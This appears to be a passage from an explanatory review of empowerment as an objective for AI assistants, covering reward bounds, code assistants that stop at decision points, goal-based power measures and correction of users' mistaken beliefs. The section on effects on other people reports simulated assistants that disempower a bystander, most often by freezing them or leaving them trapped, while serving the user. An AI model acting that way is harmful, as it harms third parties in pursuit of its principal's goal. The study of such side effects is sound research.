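Myers and colleagues prove that under certain assumptions, effective empowerment sets a minimum for the person's average reward. With a long enough horizon (γ close to 1),

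$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J$$

where J is the person's reward, averaged over everything they might want, and β is how strongly they respond to differences in reward. Squaring both sides shows that empowerment is at most a constant times the squared reward. If β is 10 and J can range from 0 to 1, an empowerment of 1 (in natural units, or 1.44 bits) guarantees that J is at least 0.27.

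The proof has two main steps.

1. In the very long run, a single action has almost no effect of its own on where the person ends up. It still helps to predict the distant future, but only because it shows what the person is trying to achieve. The action therefore can't reveal more about the distant future than about the person's reward.
2. The person follows the Boltzmann model, so their actions reveal their reward only if some actions are clearly better for them than others. If nothing they do affects their reward, they choose at random and reveal nothing. Informative actions therefore imply that the person has some reward to gain.

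The inequality gives only a minimum. A helper that increases empowerment raises this minimum, but the actual reward could still fall.

The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, and that the person's reward is equally likely to favour any state. The second assumption can easily fail. Suppose a robot can open either a kitchen or a storeroom with four cupboards. If the person is equally likely to want the kitchen or any one of the cupboards, opening the storeroom is right 80% of the time. It also lets the person reach five places, including where they are standing, for an empowerment of 2.32 bits, compared with two places and one bit if the robot opens the kitchen.

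But if 90% of people want the kitchen, opening the storeroom helps only one person in ten, and its potential empowerment is still 2.32 bits. Effective empowerment is also higher for the storeroom (0.67 bits) than for the kitchen (0.47 bits) if people stay where they are when they can't reach the place they want. This is because the few people who use the storeroom are hard to predict, which raises effective empowerment more than the many who would predictably walk into the kitchen.

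Myers and colleagues note that uneven rewards require a correction that favours the states people are more likely to want. That would fix the example, but the helper would again need to estimate what people want. Similarly, Ji and colleagues prove that potential empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to a new goal when there are finitely many states and rewards are evenly spread. If rewards are uneven, a highly empowered state may provide no such ability.

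### Code assistants that stop at decisions

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to language models that suggest code. These assistants often guess wrong about what the programmer wants and write a long passage that the programmer then has to fix. Ellis and colleagues train the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where the programmer has a real choice.

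The method needs only existing programs. It cuts a program at a random point, and a language model estimates the probability of each following piece of text. The training example is the longest continuation whose combined probability stays above a threshold. For example, if the next four pieces have probabilities of 99%, 98%, 95% and 60%, the combined probability is 92% for the first three and 55% for all four. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant learns to write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

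A programmer who types predictable text has little influence on the result, so the assistant can type that text without removing a real choice. Unpredictability is only an upper limit on influence, because a variable name may be hard to predict and still make no difference to what the program does.

Ellis and colleagues trained three small assistants and had each one help a larger language model, which played the programmer, with 554 competition problems. In one set of tests, the programmer solved 28% of the problems with the best trained assistant and 17% with the best alternative built on the same model. For the other two assistants, the results were 22% against 20% and 25% against 17%. The abstract reports an average improvement of 192% over a fine-tuned baseline, but in the detailed results only one assistant achieved an improvement that large, and with only one simulated programmer.

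Eighteen people then tried the new assistant and an untrained one whose suggestions had a length limit. Fourteen (78%) said they preferred the new one. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other, and later deleted less of the text they had accepted. The new assistant also made fewer and shorter suggestions, so people may have preferred it partly because it interrupted them less. For this study, Ellis and colleagues used a threshold of only about 6%, which lets the assistant write much further ahead than the 80% they used in the simulations. They did not report whether people solved the problems more often.

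Sturgeon and colleagues found that existing assistants gave low to moderate support for people's agency, and that this support didn't consistently improve as models became more capable. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on respecting unusual values. In the tests for this, a simulated user might care more about palindromes than money, and the assistant lost points for steering them back towards money.

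### Influence the person doesn't want

Empowerment can conflict with what people want. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that can travel to fewer places on holiday after having a child. Nobody would want an assistant to discourage them from having children for that reason. One reply is to give empowerment a small weight beside other aims, as Du and colleagues did with their copilot, but someone then has to choose those aims and the weight.

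A helper can also give a person influence over things they don't care about. Suppose it can give the person at the desk either a lamp with 16 colours or a height control with two settings, and the person cares only about height. The lamp gives four bits of empowerment and the height control gives one, so a helper that maximizes empowerment chooses the lamp.

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, compare empowerment with a measure that Heitzig and Potham had proposed, which starts from a list of goals:

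$$\log_2 \sum_g C_g^{\,\zeta}$$

Here $C_g$ is the probability that the person would achieve goal g if they tried, and ζ sets how much the measure favours reliable success over moderate chances at many goals. If the goals are to sit and to stand, the lamp lets the person achieve neither, so it gets the lowest possible score. A height control that always works scores 1 bit, and one that works 90% of the time scores 0.70 bits when ζ = 2.

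In simulations with random environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that such measures were correlated but agreed on the best state only about half the time. They don't claim any of the measures is safe as a helper's only objective. The goal-based measure also needs a list of goals and a model of how the person would pursue each one, which brings back some of the difficulties empowerment was supposed to avoid.

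### Correcting mistaken beliefs about the controls

Suppose someone swaps the wires behind the desk's two buttons, so that "up" lowers the desk and "down" raises it. The person using the desk still has one bit of empowerment, because the two buttons have different results. But until they notice the swap, every press does the opposite of what they intended.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine address such mistakes in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018). They assume that people act sensibly given their beliefs about the controls, but that those beliefs may be wrong. Their method has two stages.

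1. The helper watches the person do tasks whose goals it knows, and finds the beliefs about the controls that best explain their actions.
2. In later tasks, it uses those beliefs to work out what result the person expected from each action, then takes the action that really produces that result.

For example, if the person thinks each press raises the desk 1 cm when it actually raises it 5 cm, the helper turns five presses into one. It doesn't need to know why the person wants the desk 5 cm higher. In a study with 12 people playing a spacecraft-landing game, the same kind of correction helped them land more often and crash less.

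The helper has to update its correction as people learn how the controls work. Once the person knows that a press raises the desk by 5 cm, they will press once when they want 5 cm. A helper that assumed they still held their old belief would raise it by only 1 cm.

This method also doesn't help the greedy person who had one bad day with arrangement A. They misjudge how A would feel, not how the controls work, since they ask for B and get B.

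### Effects on other people

An assistant that gives one person more control can take control away from somebody else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulate a user, a bystander and an assistant on a small grid with movable boxes. The assistant is trained to help only the user. Yang and colleagues say that it disempowers the bystander if the bystander has less effective empowerment than with an assistant that acts at random. This happened in the following share of 100 random layouts for each type of assistant:

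| What the assistant can do | Assistant maximises the user's empowerment | Assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only for the two more powerful assistants, where empowerment did less harm. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant froze the bystander to stop them interfering with the user's route. The empowerment assistant had less reason to do this because its calculation already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

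Some of the harm came from doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because freeing them didn't help the user.

Yang and colleagues also trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In the 106 layouts where the user-only version had disempowered the bystander, the joint version increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user's reward fell significantly. With several bystanders, the assistant would also need to know what each of them can do.

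### A learner who needs one good option

None of these experiments involved someone who was still finding out what they like, but we can work out what empowerment recommends at the desk. The person has one bit of control over the desk each day if the robot sets up whatever they suggest, and none if it sets up A regardless. A robot that maximises their potential empowerment therefore never overrides them, and the greedy person stays with B for ever. However, always setting up the opposite of what they suggest would also give them one bit.

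Effective empowerment can fall as the person learns what they want. While they are undecided and choose each arrangement half the time, their choices have one bit of influence on the desk. Once they choose a favourite on 95% of days, the influence falls to 0.29 bits, whether or not the favourite is the better arrangement.

Extra options can also slow the person down. Adding eight mediocre arrangements would raise their potential empowerment from one bit to 3.3 bits, but someone who tries each arrangement for ten days before settling would then need 100 days instead of 20.

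The helper can't use the goal-based measure with "have a comfortable day" on the list of goals, because to calculate the person's chance of achieving that goal, it would need to know how comfortable each arrangement is, which it can't see.

Keeping options open is more useful when they could disappear. Suppose a new cupboard would permanently block arrangement A, and the robot can have the cupboard put somewhere else. In the long run, an epsilon-greedy person who chooses randomly 10% of the time loses 0.01 comfortable days per day if A stays available and 0.2 if it is blocked. The robot can prevent the larger loss without learning which arrangement is better. To help the greedy person, the robot would also have to set up A on some days against their wishes, and a robot that only maximises empowerment has no reason to do that.
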